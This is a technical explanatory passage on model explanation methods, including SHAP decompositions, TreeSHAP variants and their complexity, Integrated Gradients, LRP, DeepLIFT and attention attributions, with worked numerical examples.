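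*Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to avoid this for yes/no inputs. The method splits a model into single and joint terms, and requires each joint term to be uncorrelated, in the real data, with any function of a smaller group of its inputs. For the loan score, this gives a constant of 0.45, a debt term of +0.25 or −0.25, and nothing for income or the pair. The result is the same as with marginal removal, but the method doesn't weight unrealistic combinations as if they were common.

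The split is unique only if every combination of inputs can occur. Often some combinations can't, for example when a model represents a person's region by several yes/no inputs, exactly one of which is "yes". In such cases, Ferrere and colleagues add a penalty such as the lasso or ridge to select one split, and they acknowledge that no split is clearly the best. The explanation then depends partly on the penalty, as regularised coefficients do.

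### Confidence intervals for average scores

To rank inputs over a whole population, analysts usually average the absolute or squared SHAP values. If the model is fixed and the values are exact, the uncertainty comes only from the random sampling of people, so the ordinary standard error of an average applies. But scientists often want to know how much an input matters for the best possible prediction of the real outcome, and a fitted model only approximates that prediction.

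Whitehouse and colleagues study this second quantity. Averaging the absolute SHAP values from a fitted model gives a biased estimate of it, because the model has errors. Suppose an input has no influence on the best prediction, so its true SHAP value is zero for everyone, but errors in the fitted model give it values that scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05. Absolute values cannot cancel each other, so their average is about 0.04 rather than zero. More generally, ordinary confidence intervals would be valid only if the model's error shrank faster than 1/√n, which is practically impossible.

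Their remedy resembles double machine learning. They estimate the outcome and the SHAP values with flexible models, then subtract correction terms so that small errors in either have almost no effect on the average. For the average squared SHAP value, the errors in the SHAP values need only shrink faster than n^(−1/4), provided some related conditions also hold.

The average absolute value is harder because |φ| has a sharp corner at φ = 0, where the corrections do not work. Many people may have a φ of exactly 0, since an input can be irrelevant to some people's predictions. Whitehouse and colleagues replace |φ| with |φ| × tanh(β|φ|), a smooth curve that is nearly the same away from zero. They increase β as the sample grows so that the difference between the two curves shrinks to zero at the right rate.

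If an input is irrelevant for everyone, the estimated variance shrinks towards zero and the usual interval may be unreliable. Setting a minimum for the variance keeps the intervals valid, but makes some wider than necessary.

The intervals also require that the combinations created by marginal removal can occur in the population, and that they are not much rarer there than among the created combinations. When one input is the exact product of two others, or when sex and pregnancy are separate inputs, some of the created combinations are impossible. The real data then contain no evidence about the best prediction for them, so the theory behind the intervals does not apply.

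## Contributions in tree ensembles

TreeSHAP uses the structure of the trees in an ensemble to compute Shapley values exactly, without sampling. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) proposed it to fix faults in older scores.

### Split counts and gain

The simplest of the older scores is the split count, the number of splits in the ensemble that use an input. A more common score is gain, or impurity importance, which adds up the reductions in training error from the splits that use each input. For yes/no outcomes, programs often measure the error with an impurity index, which is zero when all the cases in a node have the same outcome. According to *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017), gain was the default in the popular software packages of the time.

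Gain is biased towards inputs with many different values, because they offer more places to split. Suppose a training set has four loans, two of which defaulted, and two inputs that have nothing to do with default. One input is a yes/no answer, with two loans in each group, and the other is the application number, which is different for every loan. Averaged over all the ways the two defaults could be distributed among the loans, a split on the yes/no answer removes a third of the squared error, while the best single split on the application number removes 56%. Further splits on the application number can isolate every loan and remove all of the error. Neither input would help with new loans, but gain measures improvement only on the training cases. Shuffling an input's values among held-out cases avoids this bias.

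Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*, also warn that importance scores often overstate the importance of continuous inputs. Their simulations show that random forests can also assign importance to an input that doesn't affect the outcome. In one simulation, the outcome depended only on the first of two inputs. A single decision tree gave the second input no importance. A random forest predicted just as accurately, but it gave the second input 16% of the total importance when the inputs were uncorrelated and 39% when their correlation was 0.9. The trees had at most two levels, and some of them probably had to use the second input because the first was not among the randomly selected inputs available.

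### Scores that fall when an input matters more

Lundberg and colleagues object to split counts and gain mainly because they are inconsistent, meaning that an input's score can fall when the model changes to rely more on that input. Their example compares two models of disease risk. Model A gives a risk of 80 to patients with both a fever and a cough, and 0 to everyone else. Model B is the same, except that it adds 10 for anyone with a cough. All four combinations of symptoms are equally common, so the average risk is 20 in model A and 25 in model B.

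Model A's tree splits on fever first and then on cough, and model B's tree does the reverse. (Both trees also split the patients with a risk of 0, because of tiny differences lost in rounding.) The table compares the scores, assuming that the trees predict their training cases perfectly.

| Score | Fever, model A | Cough, model A | Fever, model B | Cough, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split count | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
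| Gain | 400 | 800 | 800 | 625 |
| Saabas method, patient with both symptoms | 20 | 40 | 40 | 25 |
| Shapley value, same patient | 30 | 30 | 30 | 35 |

Model B relies more on cough than model A does, but its first three scores for cough are lower. The Saabas method, an early way of explaining single predictions, follows the patient's path down the tree and credits each split's input with the change in the average prediction at that split, so it considers only one order of the inputs. Most of the joint effect of fever and cough appears at the second split, so whichever symptom comes second gets most of the credit. The Shapley value averages over both orders, and cough's score rises from 30 in model A to 35 in model B.

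Lundberg and colleagues also showed model A's tree to 34 people recruited online and asked them to split the 60 points by which this patient's risk exceeds the average. Equal shares were the most popular answer. This modestly supports Shapley values, because the two symptoms play identical roles in model A, so many other rules would also split the points equally.

### How TreeSHAP handles a leaf

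TreeSHAP has two forms, which treat unknown inputs differently. The original, path-dependent form needs only the tree and the number of training cases that reached each node. To calculate a prediction when only some inputs are known, it starts at the top of the tree and follows the applicant's branch at each split that tests a known input. When a split tests an unknown input, it follows both branches and weights their predictions by the share of training cases that went each way.

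To see how this leads to Shapley values, take a single leaf. Let R be the leaf's value times the share of training cases that reach it, which is what the leaf adds to the prediction when no inputs are known. Learning input i multiplies this amount by a factor qᵢ:

- If the applicant passes every test of input i on the way to the leaf, qᵢ is 1 divided by the share of cases that took the required branch. If the path tests the input several times, the shares are multiplied together first.
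- If the applicant fails any of these tests, qᵢ is 0.
- If the path does not test input i, qᵢ is 1.

For example, if half of the cases at a split went towards the leaf, R includes a factor of 0.5 for that split. Once the algorithm knows that the applicant goes the same way, multiplying by 2 cancels it. Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues (2026), in *QuadraSHAP*, use the term "product game" for a game like this, in which the value of a set is a product with one factor for each member. The leaf's share of input i's Shapley value is

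R(qᵢ − 1) × ∫₀¹ ∏ (1 + (qⱼ − 1)p) dp

where the product runs over all the other inputs j.

Learning input i multiplies the leaf's amount by qᵢ, so it changes that amount by (qᵢ − 1) times its previous value. The integral averages this change over which other inputs were already known. If each input becomes known at an independent, uniformly random time between 0 and 1, all orders are equally likely. When input i becomes known at time p, each other input j is already known with probability p, so its average factor is (1 − p) × 1 + p × qⱼ = 1 + (qⱼ − 1)p. We can multiply these averages because the times are independent, and integrating over p averages over the times at which input i might become known.

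A tree's prediction is the sum of what its leaves add. Because Shapley values are additive, the algorithm can compute them for each leaf of each tree separately and add up the results.

### Two explanations of one loan score

The invented lender's score is 0.2 + 0.5H, so the applicant with low income (L) and high debt (H) scores 0.7. The simplest tree for this model splits only on debt. Low income is not on any path, so its factor is always 1 and it contributes 0. High debt contributes the whole 0.25 by which the score exceeds the average.

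Another tree splits on income first and then on debt in both branches. It computes exactly the same score for every applicant.

| Leaf | Share of cases | Score | R | q for L | q for H | Contribution to L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low income, high debt | 40% | 0.7 | 0.28 | 2 | 1.25 | 0.315 |
| Low income, low debt | 10% | 0.2 | 0.02 | 2 | 0 | 0.010 |
| Higher income, high debt | 10% | 0.7 | 0.07 | 0 | 5 | −0.210 |
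| Higher income, low debt | 40% | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 | −0.040 |

In the first row, half of the applicants have low income, so L's factor is 2. Of these, 80% have high debt, so H's factor is 1/0.8 = 1.25. The average of 1 + 0.25p for p between 0 and 1 is 1.125, so L's contribution is 0.28 × (2 − 1) × 1.125 = 0.315. The four contributions add up to 0.075, and H gets the remaining 0.175.

So low income gets a contribution of 0 from one tree and 0.075 from the other, although both trees give every applicant the same score. If every feature were available, training would split on debt first, since that removes all of the error at once. But a forest that allows only income at the first split could produce the second tree. A forest with equal numbers of both trees would compute the same scores as either tree and give low income a contribution of 0.0375.

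In this example, path-dependent TreeSHAP happens to match marginal removal on the first tree and conditional removal on the second, but it often matches neither. For example, the earlier pair of trees both give a score of 0.7 to applicants with both low income and high debt and 0.2 to everybody else. For an applicant with both, the score is 0.3 above average, and marginal and conditional removal each give 0.15 to income and 0.15 to debt. Path-dependent TreeSHAP gives 0.225 to whichever input the tree splits on first and 0.075 to the other, so the input with the larger contribution differs between the two trees.

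This happens because the algorithm handles the two inputs differently. When a tree splits on income first and only the income is known, the algorithm averages over the debts of applicants with low income, as conditional removal would. When only the debt is known, it gives the two income branches equal weight, even though 80% of applicants with high debt have low income. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example with continuous inputs and shows that the method may not approach either marginal or conditional removal, even with very large datasets.

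This also limits the consistency argument. *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* describes SHAP values as consistent "even when the order in which features appear in the tree changes". That is right for fever and cough, which are independent in the example, so following both branches in proportion to the training cases is the same as marginal removal. When inputs are correlated, v itself depends on the order of the splits, so the guarantee no longer covers a comparison between two trees.

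### Comparing with background cases

The second form, interventional TreeSHAP, uses marginal removal with a set of background cases. The result depends only on the model's predictions and these cases, not on how the trees are arranged. With a single background case, interventional TreeSHAP can explain, for example, why the model gives one person a higher risk than another. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (Laberge and Pequignot, 2022) gave the first detailed proof that the algorithm works.

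The algorithm compares the applicant with one background case at a time. For each leaf, it sorts the inputs on the path by who passes the tests. If both people fail the tests of some input, no mixture of their values can reach the leaf, so the leaf contributes nothing. Otherwise, suppose only the applicant passes for a of the inputs and only the background person passes for b of them. A mixture reaches the leaf only if all of the a inputs come from the applicant and all of the b inputs come from the background person. Averaging over all orders then gives

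- leaf value × (a − 1)! × b! / (a + b)! to each of the a inputs
- −leaf value × a! × (b − 1)! / (a + b)! to each of the b inputs.

When the same applicant is compared with someone who has a higher income and low debt, the four leaves of the tree that splits on income first contribute 0.35, 0.1, −0.35 and −0.1 to low income's share, in the order of the table. These add up to zero, and high debt gets 0.5, the whole difference between the two applicants' scores. With all applicants as the background, high debt gets 0.25 and low income still gets zero, whichever tree computes the score.

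The contributions do depend on the background, however. If the lender compares the applicant only with people who have low debt, high debt gets 0.5 instead of 0.25. A small random background also adds noise, because the variance of the error is inversely proportional to the number of background cases. Filom and colleagues report that TreeSHAP's documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 background cases, and that its developers used 200 in their experiments.

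The two forms of TreeSHAP often give different attributions when the inputs are correlated. Sarpong and Commey write that they always do, but the two forms agree for the tree that splits only on debt. It can also be hard to tell which form produced a chart. The SHAP software uses the interventional form by default if the user supplies background data, while the popular boosted-tree program XGBoost has the path-dependent form built in.

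Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *TreeGrad-Ranker*, choose the path-dependent form because marginal removal uses unrealistic cases, which people can exploit to manipulate explanations. They describe the path-dependent form as a convenient approximation to conditional removal, but the trees above show how rough this approximation can be. It also shares conditional removal's main drawback, which is that it can credit an input that the predictions ignore. The interventional form seems clearly better to me for explaining a loan refusal. The path-dependent form may be good enough for a quick look at a model whose inputs are nearly independent.

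Both forms are sensitive to errors in small leaves. In *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out that, for a fixed tree, each SHAP value is a weighted sum of the leaf values. Suppose the lender trained the income-first tree on 100 loans. The leaf for higher income and high debt then contains 10 loans, 7 of which defaulted. Adding one more defaulted loan would raise the leaf's value from 0.7 to 0.727. If everything else stays the same, low income's contribution for our applicant falls by 0.008 in both forms, even though applicants with low income never reach that leaf. Zhu and colleagues add a few imaginary cases to the leaves and calculate how far each SHAP value could move, which gives an interval for each value.

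### Faster algorithms

Trying every set of inputs would take time proportional to T × L × 2ᴹ, where T is the number of trees, L the largest number of leaves in any tree and M the number of inputs. The original TreeSHAP instead goes through each tree once and tracks what proportion of the sets of each size would flow down each branch. This takes time proportional to T × L × D², where D is the depth of the deepest tree. Lundberg and colleagues could explain a boosted model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 inputs in 0.08 seconds.

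Linear TreeSHAP, from 2022, reduced the running time to O(TLD) by treating each leaf's product as a polynomial. But the way it recovers the Shapley values magnifies rounding errors. Li and colleagues found that its numerical error could be up to 10¹⁵ times as large as that of their own method, TreeGrad-Shap, which evaluates the integral over p directly.

*Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, May 2026) is a faster version of this idea, extended to interactions between any number of inputs. It uses Gauss-Legendre quadrature, which replaces an integral with a weighted sum of the function's values at a few fixed points. With n points, the result is exact for any polynomial of degree up to 2n − 1. If a path tests d different inputs, the product inside the integral is a polynomial of degree at most d − 1, so d/2 points, rounded up, are enough. Each path in the loan tree tests two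 inputs, so one point at p = 0.5 is enough. In the first row of the table, 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 gives the required 1.125.

Quadrature-TreeSHAP always uses eight points, which gives exact results for paths with up to 16 different inputs. For longer paths, Wettenstein and colleagues found that the remaining error was below the rounding error of the output. Their hardest test included paths with up to 48 different inputs. On that dataset, the original TreeSHAP became numerically unstable once the trees were more than 32 levels deep, while Quadrature-TreeSHAP remained stable.

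Using the same eight points everywhere also suits modern processors, which can apply one operation to several numbers at once. On 12 XGBoost models, Quadrature-TreeSHAP was between 1.06 and 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP on an ordinary processor, with a median of 3.84. In the best case, the time to explain 1,000 predictions fell from 8.3 seconds to 0.8. For interactions between pairs of inputs, it was between 3.8 and 58 times as fast. XGBoost's developers have merged the code for ordinary processors, so users will get the faster calculation without changing their programs.

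These speedups apply to the path-dependent form, which still gives the two loan trees different explanations. Wettenstein and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say the form is popular because it is efficient.

The interventional form used to be much slower because it compared every case with every background case. For 10,000 applicants and 1,000 background cases, that meant 10 million comparisons per tree. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) credits PLTreeShap, a 2023 method, with making computation time grow with the sum of the two case counts instead of their product, by processing the trees and the background data in advance.

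Filom and colleagues avoid a separate background sample for CatBoost, which builds symmetric trees. All the splits on one level of a symmetric tree use the same input and threshold, so a tree of depth 8 involves at most eight inputs. This makes it practical to calculate the Shapley values for every leaf in advance from the whole training set and store them in a table. For a model with 1,000 trees trained on 10 million cases, building the tables took 51 seconds on a single thread, and explaining 100 predictions then took 0.07 seconds. With methods like these, speed is no longer a strong reason to prefer the path-dependent form.

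### Which explanations are hard to compute

The fast algorithms work because the ensemble adds up its trees' outputs. Some classifiers instead take a majority vote, with each tree voting to approve or refuse. A tree's vote then changes the outcome only if the other trees are almost evenly divided, so analysts can't explain the trees separately and add up the results.

Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, show that the difficulty of computing Shapley values depends on how features are removed and how the ensemble combines its trees. With marginal removal, the computation takes polynomial time for single trees and for ensembles that add up their outputs, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. With conditional removal based on a dataset, the problem is NP-hard even for a single tree,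 so an efficient algorithm for it would also solve a large class of problems that have no known efficient algorithm. For majority-vote ensembles, the problem is NP-hard even with the simplest kind of removal, a comparison with one reference case.

Their proof for majority votes converts 3-SAT, a logic problem, into a forest. The problem is to decide whether any assignment of true or false to a list of variables satisfies m conditions, each involving up to three variables. The forest has one tree for each condition, which votes yes if the condition holds and an extra input is on. Another m − 1 trees always vote no, so the forest predicts yes only if all m conditions hold and the extra input is on.

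If we compare a case in which every input is on with a reference case in which every input is off, mixtures of the two include every possible assignment of the variables. The extra input's Shapley value is therefore positive if some assignment satisfies all the conditions, and zero otherwise. Any method that computes this value efficiently could also be used to solve the puzzle quickly.

A forest that averages its trees' probabilities avoids this problem. A boosted classifier also avoids it if the explanation covers the sum of the trees' outputs and not the yes/no decision based on that sum. But a refused applicant may care more about the decision, and an input can contribute to a score without affecting the decision, as income did for the applicant with a guarantor.

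Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, study Shapley values alongside two kinds of explanation that deal directly with the decision. A sufficient reason is a set of inputs whose values guarantee the decision, whatever the other inputs are. A contrastive reason is a set of inputs that could reverse the decision if they changed. If the lender calculates the score as 0.2 + 0.5H and refuses everyone who scores above 0.5, high debt is both a sufficient and a contrastive reason for refusal, and low income alone is neither. Both definitions depend only on the model's decisions, so the two loan trees have the same sufficient and contrastive reasons.

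For a single tree, a program can quickly check whether a set of inputs is a sufficient reason or find the smallest contrastive reason, but finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard. Bassan and colleagues show that for majority-vote ensembles, all of these tasks and computing Shapley values are hard, even if every tree is very small. The trees in the logic puzzle, for example, use at most four inputs each.

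These results concern exact answers in the worst case. A particular forest may still be easy to explain, and analysts can estimate Shapley values by sampling. For a fixed number of trees, most of these tasks take polynomial time, although finding the smallest sufficient reason remains hard. But the algorithms may have to consider every combination of one leaf from each tree, and the number of combinations grows from a million for three trees with 100 leaves each to 10²⁰⁰ for 100 trees of that size.

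## Contributions in neural networks

A neural network has no leaves to add up, so the fast algorithms for trees do not work on it. But backpropagation, which is also used in training, can quickly compute the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes with each input. This takes one pass from the output back to the inputs, even for an image with thousands of pixels.

In a linear model, the slopes are the coefficients, and multiplying each by its input's value gives the input's contribution compared with a row of zeros. Gradient times input applies the same formula to a network:

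contribution of input j = xⱼ × ∂f/∂xⱼ

where ∂f/∂xⱼ is the slope for input j at the case in question.

### When the slope is zero

The formula can fail badly when the output has stopped rising. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, illustrate this with the function

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂)

In a neural network with two inputs, the output might be 0 when both inputs are 0, rise until they sum to 1, and then stay at 1. When both inputs are 1, a small change in either has no effect, so contributions calculated from the slopes are zero, even though the inputs together raised the output from 0 to 1. Researchers call this saturation. Setting one input back to 0 does not reveal its effect either, because the other is enough to keep the output at 1.

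Saturation also occurs in large networks. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), an image classifier's score for the correct class rose early and then flattened as a photograph was gradually brightened from black. The slopes at the full photograph therefore give little information about how the network reached its answer.

Gradient times input can also jump when the input changes only slightly. Another of Shrikumar and colleagues' examples is a single unit that computes max(0, x − 10). At x = 9.9, the output and the contribution are both 0. At x = 10.1, the output is only 0.1, but the contribution is 10.1.

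### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients avoids both problems by adding up slopes along a path instead of using only the slope at the end. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed moving in a straight line from a baseline x′ to the case x. Input j then receives

IGⱼ = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The fraction α is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the case. The integral is the average slope along the path, and the first factor is the input's change from the baseline to the case.

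In the saturation example, with (0, 0) as the baseline, both inputs equal α at fraction α of the path. Their sum is below 1 for the first half of the path, where both slopes are 1, and above 1 for the second half, where both slopes are 0. The average slope for each input is therefore 0.5, and each input contributes 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The two contributions add up to 1, which is the full increase in the output.

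In practice, a program averages the slopes at points along the path. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the sum of the contributions within 5% of the correct total, although a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. Completeness makes the result easy to check, because the program needs more points if the contributions do not add up to the correct total.

Besides completeness, the method satisfies versions of the other Shapley axioms (symmetry, dummy and additivity). If the case and the baseline differ in only one input and have different predictions, that input gets a non-zero score. The method also satisfies implementation invariance, which means that inputs get the same scores in any two networks that compute the same function. The examples of the rescaled networks and the two loan trees showed why a method should do this.

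Sundararajan and colleagues argued that Integrated Gradients is the only method using one path that satisfies axioms like these. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) notes these counterexamples and proves four new versions of the claim, each with a different set of axioms.

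Integrated Gradients is not the only reasonable method. If a model returns the smaller of two inputs, and the inputs are 1 and 3, Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output of 1 to the smaller input, because raising the larger input alone would not increase the output at any point on the path. Shapley values give each input 0.5, because removing either one would make the output zero. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective".

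Integrated Gradients has helped developers find mistakes. It showed that the name "Charles" counted as evidence for a yes/no question in a network that classified questions by the type of answer they need. In a chemistry network, it gave identical scores to atoms with different neighbours. Sundararajan and colleagues traced this to the network's design, which did not properly combine atom and bond information.

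### How the baseline changes the answer

With a baseline of (0.5, 0), the output in the saturation example starts at 0.5, leaving 0.5 to explain. The inputs' sum reaches 1 a third of the way along the path. The first input moves by 0.5 and contributes 0.5 × ⅓ ≈ 0.17, while the second moves by 1 and contributes 0.33. With a baseline of (0, 1), the output is already 1, and both contributions are 0.

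For images, the usual baseline is a black image, in which every pixel is zero. A black pixel then has xⱼ − x′ⱼ = 0, so it gets a score of zero however large its slope is. If the network recognises a killer whale by its black back, the explanation cannot highlight the back. With a white baseline, the whale's white patches would get a score of zero instead.

*Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2022) compared a black baseline with 1,000 randomly chosen training images for a network that classifies small photographs. The black baseline gave dark pixels little credit, even when they formed an important part of the object. Averaging the scores over the 1,000 images gave those pixels much more credit. The bias appeared with both Integrated Gradients and the paper's own method.

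A baseline of zero can be even stranger in tabular data. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes a model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. With a baseline of zero, a blood sugar of zero would get no importance, even though it would be fatal. The article also tests blurred and random baselines for images. A blurred baseline gives more importance to fine detail, because smooth areas hardly change when blurred. A random baseline will match some pixels by chance, but averaging over many random baselines reduces this problem.

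The baseline also determines what a prediction is compared with. Chen, Lundberg and Lee explained a network's estimate of a 74-year-old man's risk of dying within 15 years. His age and sex mattered most when he was compared with the general population. When he was compared with other older men, his sex no longer mattered, his age mattered less, and physical activity mattered much more. The second comparison would probably be more useful to a doctor advising him, since the man can change how much he exercises.

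### Averaging over noisy copies

Maps of raw gradients often look like scattered dots. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suggested that the gradients of image networks fluctuate sharply between images that look identical to people. Their method averages the gradients from perhaps 50 copies of the image, each with different random noise added. Noise with a standard deviation of 10–20% of the range of pixel values usually gave clear maps, and more than 50 copies made little visible difference.

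SmoothGrad does not solve saturation if the flat region is wider than the noise. In the saturation example, noise of 20% would give an average slope of only about 0.0002. *AdaptGrad* (2024) adds that the noise pushes some pixels outside their valid range, which introduces more errors.

A cleaner map isn't necessarily more accurate. Smilkov and colleagues judged their maps mostly by eye because they had no correct answers to compare them with. Guided backpropagation produces particularly sharp maps by discarding negative slopes on the way back through the network. Deng, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, cite a proof that this method largely reconstructs the input image instead of showing how the network made its decision.

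### Passing relevance back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) takes the output as the total amount to distribute. It divides this amount among the units of the last hidden layer, then divides each unit's share among the units that feed into it, and so on until it reaches the inputs. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, define it by a conservation law, which requires every layer's relevance to add up to the same total. Many rules satisfy this law. The basic one divides a unit's relevance in proportion to what each input added to the unit's sum:

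relevance from unit k to input i = (xᵢ × wᵢₖ / sₖ) × relevance of unit k

where wᵢₖ is the weight between them and sₖ is the unit's sum.

Take the earlier network with two hidden units,

f(x) = max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, x₁ − x₂)

at x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1. As before, the units output 4 and 2, and the prediction is 2. The first unit's relevance is 4, and the second's is −2 because the network subtracts its output.

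- In the first unit, x₁ added 3 to the sum of 4 and x₂ added 1, so they get 3 and 1.
- In the second unit, x₁ added 3 to the sum of 2 and x₂ added −1, so they get 3/2 × (−2) = −3 and −1/2 × (−2) = 1.

In total, x₁ gets 0 and x₂ gets 2, which add up to the prediction. Gradient times input gives the same result. Sarpong and Commey point out that this is generally true of ReLU networks without constant terms, if one ignores a small adjustment for numerical stability.

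When a network has constant terms, some of the relevance may not reach the inputs. In the saturation example, the hidden unit outputs 0 and the network's output of 1 comes entirely from the constant, so the basic rule assigns zero relevance to both inputs.

The rule also becomes unstable when a unit's sum is close to zero. If two inputs add 3 and −2.9, the sum is 0.1 and their shares are 30 and −29 times the unit's relevance. Bach and colleagues suggest adding a small number to the denominator. Adding 0.1 halves the shares to 15 and −14.5, but then half of the unit's relevance is not passed on to the inputs. Alternatively, one can distribute the positive and negative parts separately.

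### DeepLIFT and differences from a reference

DeepLIFT, by Shrikumar and colleagues, explains the difference between a prediction and the prediction for a reference case, or baseline. It runs both cases through the network and records how much each unit changes between them. Its Rescale rule replaces each unit's slope with the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its summed input.

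In the saturation example, with (0, 0) as the reference, the hidden unit's sum falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0. The ratio of the change in output to the change in the sum is −1/−2 = 0.5, although the slope at −1 is zero. Each input lowered the sum by 1 and therefore the unit's output by 0.5. Since the network subtracts that output, each input contributes 0.5 to the prediction.

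The Rescale rule can miss effects that cancel inside a unit. In the two-unit network, it gives x₁ a contribution of zero, as LRP does, but setting x₁ to zero would halve the prediction from 2 to 1. Shrikumar and colleagues' second rule, RevealCancel, applies the positive and negative changes to each unit's sum in both orders and averages their effects. In the second unit, x₁ raises the output by 3 if it comes first and by 2 if x₂ has already lowered the sum, for an average of 2.5. x₂ lowers the output by 0 if it comes first and by 1 if it comes second, for an average of 0.5. The network subtracts this unit's output from the first unit's, so x₁ gets 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 and x₂ gets 1 + 0.5 = 1.5.

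The table compares the methods on both examples, always with a baseline of zeros where the method needs one.

| Method | Saturation example at (1, 1) | Two-unit network at (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0 and 0 | 0 and 2 |
| LRP, basic rule | 0 and 0 | 0 and 2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 2 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 2 |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 1.5 |
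| Shapley values | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 1.5 |

Shrikumar and colleagues saw the same problem in a network trained on simulated DNA. One task was to recognise sequences containing two particular patterns. Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and the Rescale rule sometimes missed one of the patterns, although the answer depended on both. Using RevealCancel in the network's last hidden layer corrected this.

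Unlike Integrated Gradients, neither LRP nor DeepLIFT guarantees equal scores for networks that compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues compare

max(0, max(0, x₁) − 1 − max(0, x₂)) and max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − max(0, x₂))

which have the same output for all inputs. At (3, 1), the output is 1. With a reference of (0, 0), the Rescale rule gives 1.5 and −0.5 for the first network but 2 and −1 for the second. The scores differ only because the second network subtracts 1 a step earlier.

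### DeepSHAP

DeepSHAP uses DeepLIFT to approximate Shapley values with marginal removal. For each unit, the Rescale rule treats all the inputs as one group and divides the unit's change among them proportionally, while RevealCancel splits them into two groups. Exact Shapley values would consider every input separately. Passing approximate values through many layers can add further errors, but this requires far fewer calculations than computing exact Shapley values.

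The original version used the average case as its only reference. Chen, Lundberg and Lee show that for nonlinear models one should instead explain the prediction relative to each of many background cases and average the results. Suppose half of the background cases in the saturation example are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1). Their average, (0.5, 0.5), already has an output of 1, so comparing the case (1, 1) with it gives each input a contribution of 0. But the average output of the background cases is 0.5, so the contributions should add up to 0.5. Averaging the contributions from the comparisons with (0, 0) and (1, 1) gives each input 0.25, which produces the correct total.

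Their generalised version also works for a chain of different models. A bank might feed an applicant's credit score, calculated by another company, into its own model. The bank can calculate how much the credit score contributed and send that amount to the company, which divides it among the original inputs. Neither has to reveal its model. The method was about ten times as fast as methods that use only a model's predictions, but it doesn't guarantee implementation invariance. For high-stakes decisions, Chen, Lundberg and Lee suggest exact methods or interpretable models where feasible.

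### Why attention weights are not attributions

Language models represent each token of a text as a list of numbers called a vector. Nearly all are transformers, networks that use attention to move information between tokens. At each position, an attention layer computes a weighted average of vectors from the available tokens. The weights are positive and sum to 1, like shares of a total, but they don't necessarily measure how much each token contributes to the output.

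An attention weight measures only how much of a token's vector enters the average, but the token's effect on the output also depends on what the vector contains. Suppose one token has a weight of 0.9 and its vector would raise the output by 0.1 at full weight, while another has a weight of 0.1 and its vector would lower the output by 5. The first contributes 0.09 and the second −0.5. The second token has the larger effect despite its smaller weight, and a positive weight cannot show that the effect is negative.

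In later layers, the vector at a token's position contains information from other tokens, so a large attention weight on the word "bank" might reflect information from a paragraph earlier. Attention rollout multiplies the weights across layers to account for this mixing, but it still leaves out what the vectors contain. Information also travels through parts of the network other than attention, an objection Sundararajan and colleagues raised in 2017 about an older kind of network that combined attention with a memory.

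Relevance propagation can take the vectors into account, but its basic rule divides relevance among the terms of a sum, whereas attention multiplies weights by vectors. For the product x₁ × x₂ at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, gradient times input gives each factor 6, for a total of 12, although the output is 6. One method treats the attention weights as constants and passes all the relevance to the vectors. This conserves the total but does not explain why the model attended to those tokens. Another method, AttnLRP, divides the relevance equally between the two factors, which gives 3 and 3 here, and then continues back through the calculation of the weights. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) tests a third option, which uses a rule based on Shapley values to conserve relevance through that calculation.

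### Explaining long prompts

To explain a word that a language model produces, Integrated Gradients computes a score for every number in each token's vector and adds up the scores for each token. A common baseline is a vector of zeros, which does not correspond to any real text.

Deleting a word often makes a sentence ungrammatical, and *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that the model may then be responding partly to the broken text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) concludes that masking a token is a valid test only if the model saw masked text during training. Slopes avoid broken text, but they describe the effect of tiny changes to the word's vector, while people want to know what would happen without the word.

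Tokens also interact strongly. Suppose a model that scores film reviews gives +1 to "good" alone, 0 to "not" alone and −1 to "not good". The Shapley values are then −1 for "not" and 0 for "good". "Not" has no effect without "good", but a reader might conclude from these values that the model ignored "good".

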